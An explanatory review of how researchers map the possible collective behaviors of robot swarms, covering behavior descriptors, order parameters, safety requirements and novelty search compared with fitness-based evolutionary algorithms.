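# Mapping the possible behaviors of robot swarms with novelty search and quality-diversity methods

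## Robot swarms and the question of what they can do

A robot swarm is a group of many robots, usually simple and identical, that act together without a leader or a central plan. Each robot runs a controller, a rule or program that determines its movements using only its own sensor readings. The group can nevertheless form large patterns, such as a tight cluster or a rotating ring. Researchers call a pattern an emergent behavior when it results from local interactions between the robots and no single robot's controller describes it. Starling flocks and fish schools are the usual comparisons from nature.

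Neither "swarm" nor "emergence" has an agreed definition. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, report that engineers tend to count a drone light show as a swarm, whereas biologists and psychologists do not, because they also consider the process that produces the picture. Vega and Nowzari distinguish three kinds of emergence. In nominal emergence, the link from parts to whole is plain, as in a clock. In weak emergence, the parts clearly produce the whole but the mechanics in between are obscure, as in a starling flock. In strong emergence, nobody can reduce the whole to its parts, and their example is consciousness. Robot swarms normally show weak emergence, but even this classification depends on what an observer knows. Six objects moving evenly around a circle could be points on one rigid turning frame, floats in a current, or robots reacting to one another,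 and an observer cannot tell which from their paths alone.

### A swarm that gathers using one bit of information

In *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, Gauci, Chen and colleagues built one of the simplest working swarms. They used the e-puck, a disk-shaped robot about 7 cm across with two independently driven wheels, and reduced its camera to a one-bit sensor that reads 1 if another robot is straight ahead and 0 if not. The robot is computation-free, meaning it stores nothing and does no arithmetic. Its controller maps each reading to a fixed pair of wheel speeds, so four numbers specify the whole controller: the left and right speeds when the sensor reads 0, then the left and right speeds when it reads 1. Each speed ranges from −1 (full speed backward) to 1 (full speed forward).

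The best controller they found was (−0.7, −1, 1, −1). With no robot ahead, an e-puck backs around a circle with a radius of about 14 cm. With a robot ahead, it spins on the spot until the view is clear. These four numbers do not specify a cluster or a meeting point, yet in 27 of 30 trials all 40 robots gathered into one cluster within 15 minutes. On average, 98.6% of the robots ended up in the largest cluster.

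The way the robots gathered is also hard to predict from the rule. Small clusters formed first and then moved slowly toward each other. If a robot on the edge of a cluster had no other cluster in view, it would back away and come to rest elsewhere on the edge. As many robots did this, the whole cluster drifted, which Gauci and colleagues compare to convection. The more obvious rule, to drive straight toward any robot in sight, performed worse.

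They found this controller in a simulator, a program that moves virtual robots in small time steps. At each step it calculates each sensor's reading, sets the wheel speeds accordingly, updates the robots' positions and resolves collisions. Swarm research relies heavily on simulators because physical trials are slow. Gauci and colleagues compared 194,481 controllers, and running a single 15-minute trial of each on real robots would have taken more than five years.

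### Five recurring patterns

Aggregation is one of five collective patterns that Brown, Turner and colleagues identified in simulated robots of this kind in *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities*. The same five appear in most later work. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) give a sample controller for each pattern, in the same four-number form, for their own simulator.

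| Pattern | What the robots do | Sample controller |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | The robots spiral together into a single cluster. | (−0.7, −1, 1, −1) |
| Dispersal | The robots spiral away from one another and spread out. | (0.2, 0.7, −0.5, −0.1) |
| Cyclic pursuit | The robots form an evenly spaced circle that revolves. | (−0.7, 0.3, 1, 1) |
| Milling | The robots keep circling after one another without ever forming a perfect circle. | (0.6, 1, 0.4, 0.5) |
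| Wall following | The robots spread out to the boundary and slide along the walls. | (1, 0.9, 1, 1) |

Usage varies a little: Vega and Nowzari apply the word "milling" to the evenly spaced circle that Brown and colleagues call cyclic pursuit.

A reader can tell a good deal from the numbers about how one robot will move, but very little about what the group will do. A robot with the milling controller drives forward in a circle and, when another robot is ahead, slows down and takes a wider curve. Few people would infer from this that two dozen such robots will mill.

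### Three questions about rules and behavior

Brown and colleagues sort research on swarms by the question being studied. Most researchers start from a desired behavior and look for rules that produce it, as Gauci and colleagues did with aggregation. Others start from a given set of rules and try to determine the resulting collective behavior. Brown and colleagues proposed also asking which collective behaviors are possible at all, given only the robots' capabilities, such as their sensors and computing power. This question had received little attention.

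Predicting a swarm's behavior from known rules is already difficult. Vega and Nowzari note that often the only way to find out is to run the system and watch. Mathematical analysis can sometimes predict the outcome without a run, but it is easy to get wrong, as the aggregation controller shows. Gauci and colleagues published a proof that two robots running this controller always meet. Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, found a gap in that proof. It assumes that two robots whose circles lie close enough together must eventually gather, but both robots can back around the same circle indefinitely without either facing the other. The pair failed to gather in 4.24% of 10,000 simulations from random starting positions.

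Steinberg and Solovey then proved the stronger result that no four-number controller gathers every number of robots from every starting position. They divided the controllers into 36 categories by the type of motion each sensor reading triggers, and for each category they described an arrangement of robots that never gathers. With the controller of Gauci and colleagues, robots placed in back-to-back pairs never gather, because each robot tries to reverse and blocks the other.

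Gauci and colleagues had earlier run 1,000 simulations with between 100 and 1,000 robots, and every one ended in a single cluster. This does not strictly contradict the proof, which assumes perfect sensors, no wheel slip and robots that cannot push each other. But Steinberg and Solovey also showed that, under those assumptions, an even number of robots, four or more, placed at random in a large enough area has a nonzero probability of never aggregating. A long run of successful simulations can therefore miss starting positions that lead to failure.

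### The behavior discovery problem

Brown and colleagues state the question about capabilities formally. A capability model C = (S, M, A) consists of a robot's sensors S, its memory and computation M, and its actuators A, meaning its motors and any other means of acting on the world. The controller space U(C) is the set of all controllers that a robot with those capabilities could run. With E for the environment and B for the set of collective behaviors, there is a mapping

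Φ: U(C) × E → B

that assigns to each controller, run in that environment, the collective behavior that results. The problem is to find the image of Φ, which is the set of behaviors that at least one controller in U(C) produces.

For the robots of Gauci and colleagues, S is the one-bit sensor, A is the pair of wheels, and M is only the fixed link between readings and speeds. U(C) is the set of all lists of four numbers between −1 and 1, which form a four-dimensional cube. The image also depends on the environment. Wall following needs walls, so the same robots have a different image in an open field.

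The formula treats Φ as a function, so each controller has exactly one behavior in a given environment, but the aggregation controller gathers two robots from most starting positions and fails to gather them from others. The formula also requires a way to decide when two runs show the same behavior. Brown and colleagues concede that the boundaries between types of behavior are subjective and may never have an objective definition. Researchers also cannot inspect B directly. They have to sample controllers, simulate them and infer the behavior from the simulation, as Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*. They add that researchers and practitioners still cannot fully explore the behaviors open to a swarm.

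### Why exhaustive search fails

The direct approach would be to simulate every controller, which is nearly feasible for one-bit robots. Gauci and colleagues allowed each of the four numbers 21 values, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 21⁴ = 194,481 controllers, and ran 100 simulations of each. At a thousand simulations a second, this would take under six hours.

The method becomes impractical for even slightly more capable robots. Mattson and Brown gave each robot a second one-bit sensor, mounted at an adjustable angle. Two sensors have four possible combined readings, so the controller needs eight wheel speeds, and with ten possible angles the grid grows to 21⁸ × 10, or about 378 billion controllers. (Mattson and Brown print a figure ten times too large.) The same computer, still running 100 simulations per controller, would need about 1,200 years. A third sensor would raise the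 number of wheel speeds to sixteen and the grid to more than 10²¹ controllers, before counting any angles.

These machines are still very limited. Brown and colleagues mention the Kilobot, a cheap research robot that moves on two vibrating motors and has 32 kilobytes of program memory. Its controller space contains every program that fits in that memory, and 32 kilobytes can hold 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ different bit patterns, a number with almost 79,000 digits. Most of these patterns are useless, but no one could search through them all to find the useful ones.

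Apart from the computing time, a search for everything a swarm can do is hard because there is no task by which to score the controllers. Gauci and colleagues had a task, so they could reduce each simulation to one number, which measured how scattered the robots were over time, and keep the controller with the best average. Without a task, a person or program has to tell the behaviors apart, and most of them are uninteresting. When Mattson and Brown drew 1,000 one-sensor controllers at random, 777 produced no collective pattern.

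### How an evolutionary algorithm searches

Researchers therefore sample the controller space selectively, most often with an evolutionary algorithm. This is a search procedure modeled loosely on natural selection, and it needs no equation linking controllers to results. It works in a loop:

1. The program creates a population of controllers, typically at random. For a one-bit robot, each controller's "genome" is simply its list of four numbers.
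2. It evaluates each controller by running a simulated swarm and computing a score, called the fitness.
3. It selects parents, favoring the controllers with the highest fitness.
4. It produces new controllers from the parents by mutation, which makes small random changes, and by crossover, which combines parts of two parents.
5. The new controllers form the next generation, and the program returns to the evaluation step until it reaches a set limit.

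A mutation might turn (−0.7, −1, 1, −1) into (−0.7, −0.9, 1, −1). Crossover might combine the first two numbers of the aggregation controller with the last two of the cyclic pursuit controller. The resulting controller, (−0.7, −1, 1, 1), makes a robot back around in a circle until another robot is ahead and then drive straight at it.

Brown and colleagues, and later Mattson and Brown, ran 100 generations of 100 controllers, which is at most 10,000 controllers, or only about 5% of the one-sensor grid and roughly one in 38 million of the two-sensor grid. The procedure relies on similar controllers often behaving similarly, so that a small change to a good controller is more likely to work well than a random draw. It is not guaranteed to find the best controller or visit every region of the space. Gauci and colleagues found good aggregation controllers in several separate regions, and a search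 that settles in one of them can easily miss the others.

If the fitness function measures success at a task, the algorithm discards behaviors that do not help with it. Brown and colleagues point out that Gauci's group had already found cyclic pursuit in one-bit robots but treated it as a dead end on the way to aggregation. A search for the full range of behaviors has to reward something other than task success. Brown and colleagues used novelty search, which rewards behaviors that differ from those already found.

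### Defense research and the question of assurance

Defense laboratories have taken a close interest in this problem. Brown and colleagues did their study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York. In *Evolving a Repertoire of Controllers for a Multi-function Swarm*, Engebråten, Moen and colleagues (2018) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment set out to evolve a wide range of behaviors for large groups of unmanned vehicles instead of programming each one by hand, so that a user could change what the swarm does by selecting another controller. Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020) continued this work in *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, with swarms that do several jobs at once, such as quadcopters that explore an area while relaying communications.

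Armed forces also have to show that such systems work as intended. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems has a section on verification, validation, testing and evaluation. The policy text that Scharre (2023) reproduces calls for "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation". The directive also lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes of failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Both concerns are greater for swarms, because an engineer can check every line of one robot's controller and still not know what a hundred robots will do together.

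A map of possible behaviors, compiled from thousands of simulated runs, seems like a natural remedy, but it is unclear whether it can count as evidence that a swarm is safe to deploy. One discovered controller proves that a behavior is possible, at least in the simulator, whereas safety claims usually assert that a swarm will not do something, such as scatter, jam or leave its area. Steinberg and Solovey could establish a claim about all controllers of one kind because they reasoned about geometry under idealized assumptions. A search only samples controllers, so its value as safety evidence depends on how much an engineer may conclude from a behavior's absence from the map.

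## Describing collective behavior in numbers

A simulator records every robot's position and velocity at every time step. For 30 robots on a flat floor, that is 120 numbers per step, too many for comparing thousands of runs. Researchers therefore reduce each run to a behavior descriptor, a short list of numbers that serve as its coordinates in the behavior space. Runs with similar descriptors lie close together, and a search program treats them as nearly the same behavior. Whether a behavior counts as new thus depends on which numbers the researchers chose to compute.

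### Order parameters from animal groups

Biologists who study fish schools face the same problem, and many of them use order parameters, single numbers that each measure one kind of collective order. The two most common measure alignment and rotation. *Dynamical order and many-body correlations in zebrafish* gives formulas for both. The formula for alignment, or polarization, is

P = (1/N) ‖ Σ vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖ ‖

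where N is the number of individuals and vᵢ is the velocity of individual i. Dividing a velocity by its own length leaves an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of travel. The formula averages these arrows and takes the length of the result, which is 1 if everyone heads the same way and 0 if the headings cancel out.

The formula for rotation is

O = (1/N) | Σ (vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖) × (xᵢ − μ)/‖xᵢ − μ‖ |

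where xᵢ is the individual's position and μ is the center of mass, the average of all the positions. The symbol × stands for the cross product, which in a plane is a × b = aₓb_y − a_ybₓ. An individual that moves around the center contributes 1 or −1, depending on the direction, and one that moves straight toward the center or away from it contributes 0.

In *Collective States, Multistability and Transitional Behavior in Schooling Fish*, Tunstrøm, Katz and colleagues (2013) used these two numbers to classify schools of 30 to 300 golden shiners filmed in a shallow tank. They called a school polarized if P was above 0.65 and O below 0.35, milling if O was above 0.65 and P below 0.35, and a disordered "swarm" if both were below 0.35. Schools fell outside all three categories 31% to 44% of the time, depending on their size. Tunstrøm and colleagues also point out that the two numbers don't measure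 the group's density, its speed or its distance from the tank wall.

Thresholds like these are hard to apply to small groups. If N individuals head in random directions, their polarization is typically about 1/√N. That is 0.18 for 30 robots but 0.5 for four, so four robots moving at random will often look partly aligned.

Formulas with the same purpose can also give different values. *Noise-induced collective memory in schooling fish* measures rotation in a simulated school with a formula that divides each cross product by its own length. In a plane, this makes every individual count as 1 or −1, however slight its sideways movement. If robots spiral outward, all turning the same way and each heading 10 degrees away from the straight line out, the formula of Tunstrøm and colleagues gives a rotation of 0.17, while this one gives 1.

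### Five features for robot swarms

Brown and colleagues described each of their simulated runs with five numbers.

| Feature | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | (1/N) Σ ‖vᵢ‖ | How fast the robots move |
| Scatter | (1/(R²N)) Σ ‖xᵢ − μ‖² | How far they are from the center of mass |
| Radial variance | (1/(R²N)) Σ (‖xᵢ − μ‖ − d)² | How much those distances differ, where d is their average |
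| Angular momentum | (1/(RN)) Σ vᵢ × (xᵢ − μ) | Rotation, with more weight on robots far from the center |
| Group rotation | (1/N) Σ vᵢ × (xᵢ − μ)/‖xᵢ − μ‖ | Rotation, regardless of distance from the center |

R is the distance from the middle of the arena to a corner. Dividing by R or R² keeps the features comparable between arenas of different sizes. Brown and colleagues used an arena 50 robot diameters wide, so R was about 35 diameters. They averaged each feature over the last 100 time steps, so the descriptor covers only the end of a run.

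These features separate the five recurring patterns. Scatter is low for aggregation and high for dispersal and wall following. Radial variance is zero for the perfect circle of cyclic pursuit and larger for milling. Group rotation, unlike the fish biologists' measure, keeps its sign and is not divided by speed, so clockwise and counterclockwise rings get different descriptors, as do slow and fast ones.

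Angular momentum and group rotation overlap a good deal. For a ring of radius r, the angular momentum is the group rotation multiplied by r/R. Brown and colleagues found the two highly correlated but judged that each carries some distinct information. Because of this overlap, a difference in rotation enters the distance between two descriptors twice.

### A worked example with four robots

Four robots are on a circle of radius 1, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), each moving at speed 1. Their center of mass is (0, 0).

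Suppose all four robots circle counterclockwise. Their velocities are (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0), which add up to zero, so the polarization is 0. The cross product for the first robot is (0, 1) × (1, 0) = 0·0 − 1·1 = −1. The other three give the same value, so the group rotation is −1, where the minus sign means counterclockwise.

If all four instead move to the right, each velocity is (1, 0) and the polarization is 1. The cross products are 0, 1, 0 and −1, so the group rotation is 0.

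If the robots at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) circle counterclockwise while the other two circle clockwise, the velocities are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). They cancel out again, so the polarization is 0. The cross products are −1, 1, −1 and 1, so the group rotation is also 0.

| | All circle one way | All move in parallel | Two circle each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
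| Scatter | 1/R² | 1/R² | 1/R² |
| Radial variance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Angular momentum | −1/R | 0 | 0 |
| Group rotation | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Two pairs circling in opposite directions form a regular pattern that anyone watching would notice. Yet the pattern scores zero on both polarization and rotation, which is roughly what a large group in complete disorder scores. This is a case of conflation, in which visibly different behaviors receive nearly the same descriptor. (The exact zero depends on which robots are paired. If neighbors on the circle share a direction, the polarization at that moment is 0.71.)

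The table contains a second conflation, between a flock moving in parallel and two pairs circling in opposite directions. These behaviors, shown in the last two columns, have identical values on the five features of Brown and colleagues, which do not include polarization, so a search program using only those features could not distinguish them.

An extra feature can fix either case. For instance, the average absolute value of the cross products is 1 for the two pairs and 0.5 for parallel motion. But a descriptor compresses many numbers into a few, so some different runs will always have the same descriptor.

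### Descriptors that follow a run over time

Sampling a feature repeatedly keeps more information. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, simulated seven robots that had to gather in a square arena. They recorded the robots' average distance from the center of mass every 5 seconds of a 250-second run, which gave a descriptor of 50 numbers. Such a series can distinguish robots that gather immediately from robots that scatter to the walls and gather later, even if the final distance is the same for both.

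A second series of 50 numbers counted the clusters, with two robots in the same cluster if they were within 25 cm of each other. Each series conflates behaviors that the other separates. Two tight groups at opposite walls can have the same average distance from the center as seven robots spread singly around the arena, and the cluster count is the same whether two clusters are half a meter or two meters apart. Joining the two series into one of 100 numbers removed some of this conflation. The choice of series also changed which solutions the search evolved.

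Each of these descriptors was an average over ten runs from different random starting positions. Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but if a controller produces one pattern in half its runs and another in the rest, the average may describe neither.

### Generic descriptors

Researchers chose all the features described so far based on what they thought mattered. In *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, Gomes and Christensen (2013) built descriptors from the robots' sensor readings and motor commands to avoid relying on such judgments.

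To compute the "combined state count" of a run, a program reads all the sensor and motor values of each robot at every time step and rounds each value to low, medium or high. The resulting combination is the robot's state. The program counts how often the robots of the swarm were in each state, divides by the number of robots, and drops any state that accounts for less than 1% of the time. The distance between two runs is the sum of the differences between their counts, divided by the sum of all the counts. It ranges from 0 for identical counts to 1 for runs with no state in common.

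Rounding the sensor values and dropping rarely visited states keep the list manageable. In the version of the gathering task tested, nine sensor values alone allow 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, but robots in preliminary tests spent 99% of their time in a tenth of the states they visited. A weakness of the measure is that any two runs with no states in common have a distance of 1, the maximum, however similar those states are.

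Their other measure, "sampled average state", divides the run into time windows and averages each sensor and motor value over all the robots in each window. Gomes and Christensen warn that this average can be meaningless if robots are doing different things at the same time. For example, if two of the four robots on the circle drive counterclockwise and two drive clockwise, the first pair run their right wheels faster and the second pair run their left wheels faster. The average speeds of the left and right wheels are then equal, as if all four robots were driving straight ahead. The state count would distinguish the two groups because it counts each state separately.

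In searches for controllers that make robots gather, both measures did about as well as hand-made features by the end, although the hand-made features beat the state count. In a second task, where robots had to share one charging station, the hand-made features stayed somewhat ahead.

Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) explain in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* that generic measures of this kind create a very large behavior space, in which positions are hard for a person to interpret. They instead derive features mechanically from a formal description of the task. The researcher lists the groups of things in the simulation, such as robots, prey and walls, along with their changeable properties and a way to measure distance. A program then computes four types of feature: the size of each group, the average state of its members, the average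 distance between its members, and the average distance between each pair of groups.

For each feature, the program stores the average over the run and the value at the end. It also stores the length of the run, so ten features give 21 numbers and thirteen give 27. Because the features have different units, the program rescales each one by subtracting its average over the current population of controllers and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a feature with a wide range would dominate every distance between behaviors.

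An optional last step gives more weight to features that carry information about fitness. On three simulated tasks, searches with these derived features performed about as well as searches with features the researchers designed for each task. However, the weighting step doesn't help with the behavior discovery problem, because without a task there is no fitness measure.

### Too few numbers or too many

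A descriptor with too few dimensions fails to distinguish behaviors that differ in important ways, so a search program may discard an interesting controller because it looks like an old one. Adding dimensions also causes a problem, because each one multiplies the number of cells. If a researcher divides the range of each feature into ten parts, five features produce 100,000 cells, more than ten times the number of controllers that Brown and colleagues simulated. Twenty-seven features, each divided in half, produce about 134 million cells.

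The charging-station task shows the drawbacks of both longer and shorter descriptors. In 2013, Gomes and colleagues compared a descriptor of two numbers, the share of robots that survived and their average energy, with one that added average speed and average distance from the station. Speed and distance are easy to vary even when the robots are about to run out of power, so with four numbers the search mostly explored swarms in which at most one robot survived. With two numbers, it found good solutions more reliably, but it less often found one of the most energy-efficient, in which robots wait almost motionless near the station. The shorter descriptor did not record speed, so it did not distinguish this behavior from others.

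Extra dimensions slow a search down when they add freedom in directions that have little to do with the behaviors of interest. The 100-number descriptor for gathering caused no such trouble, because the reachable part of its space is much smaller than it would be if the 100 numbers were independent. Robots cannot jump across the arena between two samples, so each number limits the next, and a swarm that is split into many clusters is also spread out.

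The descriptor also affects how much variety a map appears to contain. *Rapidly adapting robot swarms with Swarm Map-based Bayesian Optimisation* (Bossens and Tarapore, 2020) maps controllers for six foraging robots with MAP-Elites, which keeps the best controller found for each cell of the behavior space. With the same robots and task, a hand-made descriptor gave a map of roughly 500 controllers, and a systematically derived one gave just over 100. A count of behaviors therefore means little without the descriptor, and counts from different descriptors are not comparable. Some researchers now train neural networks to compute the descriptor from images of the swarm, but the descriptor is still a choice, whether a person or the training makes it.

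### What motion features leave out

The five features of Brown and colleagues use each robot's position only relative to the swarm's center of mass (xᵢ − μ), so moving the entire swarm ten meters to the left changes none of them. A ring of robots in the middle of a hall has the same descriptor as an identical ring in front of a fire exit.

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out safety requirements for a swarm that stores and fetches coats in a public cloakroom. For example, a robot within 3 m of a visitor must travel at less than 0.25 m/s, and the swarm must have fewer than one collision above 0.5 m/s in a day of faultless operation. The usual motion features can't be used to check these requirements because they don't record visitors or collisions. Average speed is a poor substitute. If four robots stand still while a fifth passes a visitor at 1 m/s, the average is 0.2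 m/s, which is below the 0.25 m/s limit even though the fifth robot breaks it.

The descriptors also omit communication. Two swarms could follow identical paths and receive identical descriptors even if only one had working radios and could obey an order to stop. *AERoS* treats communication as a separate matter to test, for example by requiring that encounters with people rise by less than 10% when a tenth of the robots lose communication completely. The descriptors can also miss targeting decisions in an armed swarm, because a robot's choice of target need not alter its path before it fires. Two runs with the same movements could therefore differ in whom the swarm attacks.

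Generic descriptors could include messages or weapon commands if researchers logged them along with the motor values. But the combined state count drops any state that takes up less than 1% of the time, which for seven robots in a 250-second run means less than 17.5 seconds summed across all robots. A weapon command would probably last much less than that.

Averages also hide brief events. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested a small version of the cloakroom with five robots and runs of 200 seconds. They required that no robot enter a zone in front of the fire exit "at any time", and that fewer than 10% of the robots be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. Suppose all five robots count as stationary for 15 seconds and none do for the rest of the run. The stationary share averages 7.5%, which is under the limit, even though it reached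 100%. The worst value during the run is a suitable descriptor for such a rule.

Even a rule in this form can miss violations once researchers process the data. To verify the rules, Abeywickrama and colleagues fed their simulation results into a formal model, a simplified mathematical version of the swarm that a program can check exhaustively. They used only every 50th time step, or one per second, and averaged the data over 1,000 runs. A robot moving at its top speed of 2 m/s could cut across a corner of the forbidden zone between two samples. Averaging would also reduce a breach in a single run to a thousandth of its size.

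### Does emergence depend on the observer?

People choose the features, so it may be unclear whether a map of emergent behaviors describes the swarm or the people studying it. Vega and Nowzari argue that emergence is ultimately subjective, but they do not extend this claim to measurement. In their framework, an observer computes a few "information markers" from the robots' paths, and a group behavior is a set of marker values. For example, a swarm forms a milling circle if its average speed is above zero and its "circliness" is zero, meaning that the largest and smallest distances from the center are equal. Anyone who applies this test to the same record of positions will get the same result.

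Vega and Nowzari argue that the markers cannot settle whether the circle emerged. Their six circling objects pass the test whatever is moving them, yet they count a rigid frame as no emergence, floats in a current as nominal emergence, and robots as weak emergence, even if the robots are instructed to hold places on a circle. Two observers who know different things may therefore classify the same circle differently.

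Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, had given the observer a smaller role. Ryan describes an observation by its scope, which is the set of components and the span of time it covers, and its resolution, which is the finest difference it can register. If a pattern shows up only at a coarser resolution, the finer description already contained it in hidden form, and calling it emergent reflects the observer's limits. But some properties appear only when the scope widens. A Möbius strip made of triangles has one side, and removing any triangle leaves a surface with two sides, so one-sidedness is a property of the whole strip regardless of what an observer knows. Vega and Nowzari accept that scope and resolution matter, but hold that the observer's knowledge of the inner workings matters too.

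The scope affects the numbers for a swarm. For example, two rings of four robots might each have a radius of 1 and turn the same way, with their centers 20 units apart. Measured separately, each ring has a rotation of 1. Measured as one group of eight, they have a rotation of 0.05, because most of the movement is no longer around the common center. Both figures are correct, so a descriptor is incomplete unless it specifies which robots it covers and over what period. Ryan also argues that a plain average cannot reveal emergence, because it is the same however the components are arranged. By that standard, average speed cannot reveal collective order.

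Ryan's approach leaves only the choice of properties to the observer. Engineers can make that choice before testing and write it down. For *AERoS*, Abeywickrama and colleagues started from the hazards in the cloakroom, selected measures that could detect them, and set thresholds that were realistic for the robots. A safety engineer then reviewed the list. Two people who disagree about whether a blocked fire exit "emerged" can still agree that the robots blocked it. This is consistent with Vega and Nowzari's view that objective discussion is possible once observers state their vantage point and what they know.

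For safety purposes, this seems a good answer to the charge of subjectivity. But requirements fixed in advance cover only the hazards that somebody foresaw, and much of the reason for mapping a swarm's behaviors is to find unforeseen ones.

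## Novelty search compared with rewarding performance

With behavior descriptors, an evolutionary algorithm can select parents for novelty instead of performance. Researchers who only want to discover behaviors, such as Mattson and colleagues, use novelty as the entire fitness function. But novelty search began as a way to solve tasks, and most comparisons between it and rewarding performance use tasks with a clear measure of success.

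### Deception and the bootstrap problem

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate the problem with rewarding performance with a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end and tightens when the fingers pull apart. To get free, a person first has to push both fingers further in. A fitness function that measured how far out the fingers were would score this step low, and an evolutionary algorithm would discard it.

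Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time, because the path of rising fitness leads somewhere else. The population typically gets stuck at a local optimum, a solution that scores better than all similar ones but well below the best.

The bootstrap problem arises when a task is so hard that all the random controllers in the first generation do equally badly, so selection cannot favor any of them and the population drifts. Gomes and colleagues expected swarms to be prone to deception because so many robots interact. A designer can sometimes avoid both problems by splitting a task into easier stages, but this requires knowing the stages in advance.

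### How novelty search works

Novelty search keeps the usual evolutionary loop and replaces only the scoring. In each generation, after simulating a swarm with every controller, the program takes four steps:

1. It computes the behavior descriptor of each controller.
2. It measures the distance from each descriptor to those of the rest of the population and to those in an archive of earlier behaviors. The average of the k smallest distances is the controller's novelty score.
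3. It adds some of the new controllers to the archive.
4. It selects the controllers with the highest novelty as parents of the next generation.

The formula for the novelty score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k

where x is the controller's descriptor, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbor in the population and archive, and dist is usually the ordinary straight-line distance. The researcher chooses k by trial. A high score means that the search has rarely visited that part of the behavior space.

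The archive discourages the search from returning to behaviors it has already explored. Lehman and Stanley added a controller to the archive if the controller's novelty exceeded a threshold. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) still uses the same score and threshold rule. Gomes and colleagues instead gave every controller a 2% chance of entering the archive.

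Suppose k = 2 and the descriptor consists of scatter and rotation, each scaled from 0 to 1. The population and archive together contain four behaviors: three compact swarms at (0.1, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.1), and a widely spread one at (0.9, 0). The program scores each of two new controllers against these four.

| New behavior | Descriptor | Two smallest distances | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact cluster that turns slightly | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 |
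| Rotating ring | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ring scores much higher for novelty, although a fitness function for aggregation would score the cluster higher because its scatter is lower. Suppose the program then stores the ring and discards the cluster. A second ring at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.1 from the first ring and 0.57 from the next nearest behavior, so its novelty is 0.33. A third ring at (0.6, 0.4) has two close neighbors and scores only 0.12. The reward for making rings therefore falls as rings accumulate, and the search moves on to other behaviors. With k = 1, the second ring would have scored only 0.1, so a larger k gives the search more time to explore around a new behavior.

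### Tests in a maze

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a single simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. The fitness function measured how close to the goal the robot finished, and the descriptor for novelty search was the robot's final position. Both searches used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a controller that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. Fitness-based evolution did so in 3 of 40, about the same as with randomly assigned scores.

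Novelty search lost its advantage when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls. It then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-based evolution in 2. A robot could now reach a new final position by wandering into the space outside, without learning anything about the maze. A swarm in an open field presents the same risk, because robots can keep producing new values of scatter by driving farther apart.

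Lehman and Stanley also varied the descriptor. Recording the robot's position 200 times per run, which gives 400 numbers, did not significantly harm performance. A very coarse descriptor, recording only which of 16 squares the robot ended in, still led to solutions but took about three times as many evaluations. But when the descriptor was the fitness score, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. That score is the same for all positions at the same distance from the goal, so a robot in a dead end can look the same as one partway along the correct route. They conclude that treating different behaviors as the same does harm when it hides intermediate steps toward a solution, and can help when the differences are irrelevant to the goal.

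### Gathering seven robots

Gomes and colleagues believed their 2013 study was the first to apply novelty search to evolving swarms. In their gathering task, seven robots start at least 50 cm apart in an arena 3 m wide, and each can detect others only within 25 cm, so none starts with another in range. The controllers were neural networks evolved with NEAT, and the fitness function rewarded a low average distance between the robots and their center of mass at the end of the run.

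They ran fitness-based evolution 30 times, and novelty search 30 times with each of the three descriptors: the distance series, the cluster count and the two combined. Each run produced 250 generations of 200 controllers. They also computed the fitness of every controller that novelty search produced, but did not use it for selection.

Fitness-based evolution found good solutions in all but one run, so this task was not deceptive. Novelty search did about equally well with the combined descriptor, while using the cluster count alone gave significantly lower scores. With all three descriptors, novelty search was ahead of fitness-based evolution from about the 5th to the 40th generation.

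Gomes and colleagues compared which behaviors fitness-based evolution and novelty search with the distance descriptor explored most. They used a Kohonen map, a neural network that sorts long series of numbers into a grid of typical patterns, and reported the share of each method's controllers in seven regions of the map.

| Region | Behavior | Fitness-based evolution | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|---|
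| a | No gathering | 18.17% | 3.80% |
| b | No gathering | 22.18% | 6.39% |
| c | Gathering | 10.27% | 1.82% |
| d | Gathering | 4.57% | 1.54% |
| e | Gathering after an early period far apart | 1.23% | 2.75% |
| f | Gathering after first spreading out | 0.15% | 1.90% |
| g | Gathering after first spreading out | 0.14% | 3.50% |

Fitness-based evolution spent 40% of its effort in the first two regions, where the robots stand still or move at random. These behaviors are a local optimum because robots that stay roughly where they started at least avoid moving farther apart. Novelty search spent only 10% of its effort there, which may explain its faster start. Fitness-based evolution spent 0.3% of its effort in the last two regions, where the robots spread out before they gather, compared with 5.4% for novelty search.

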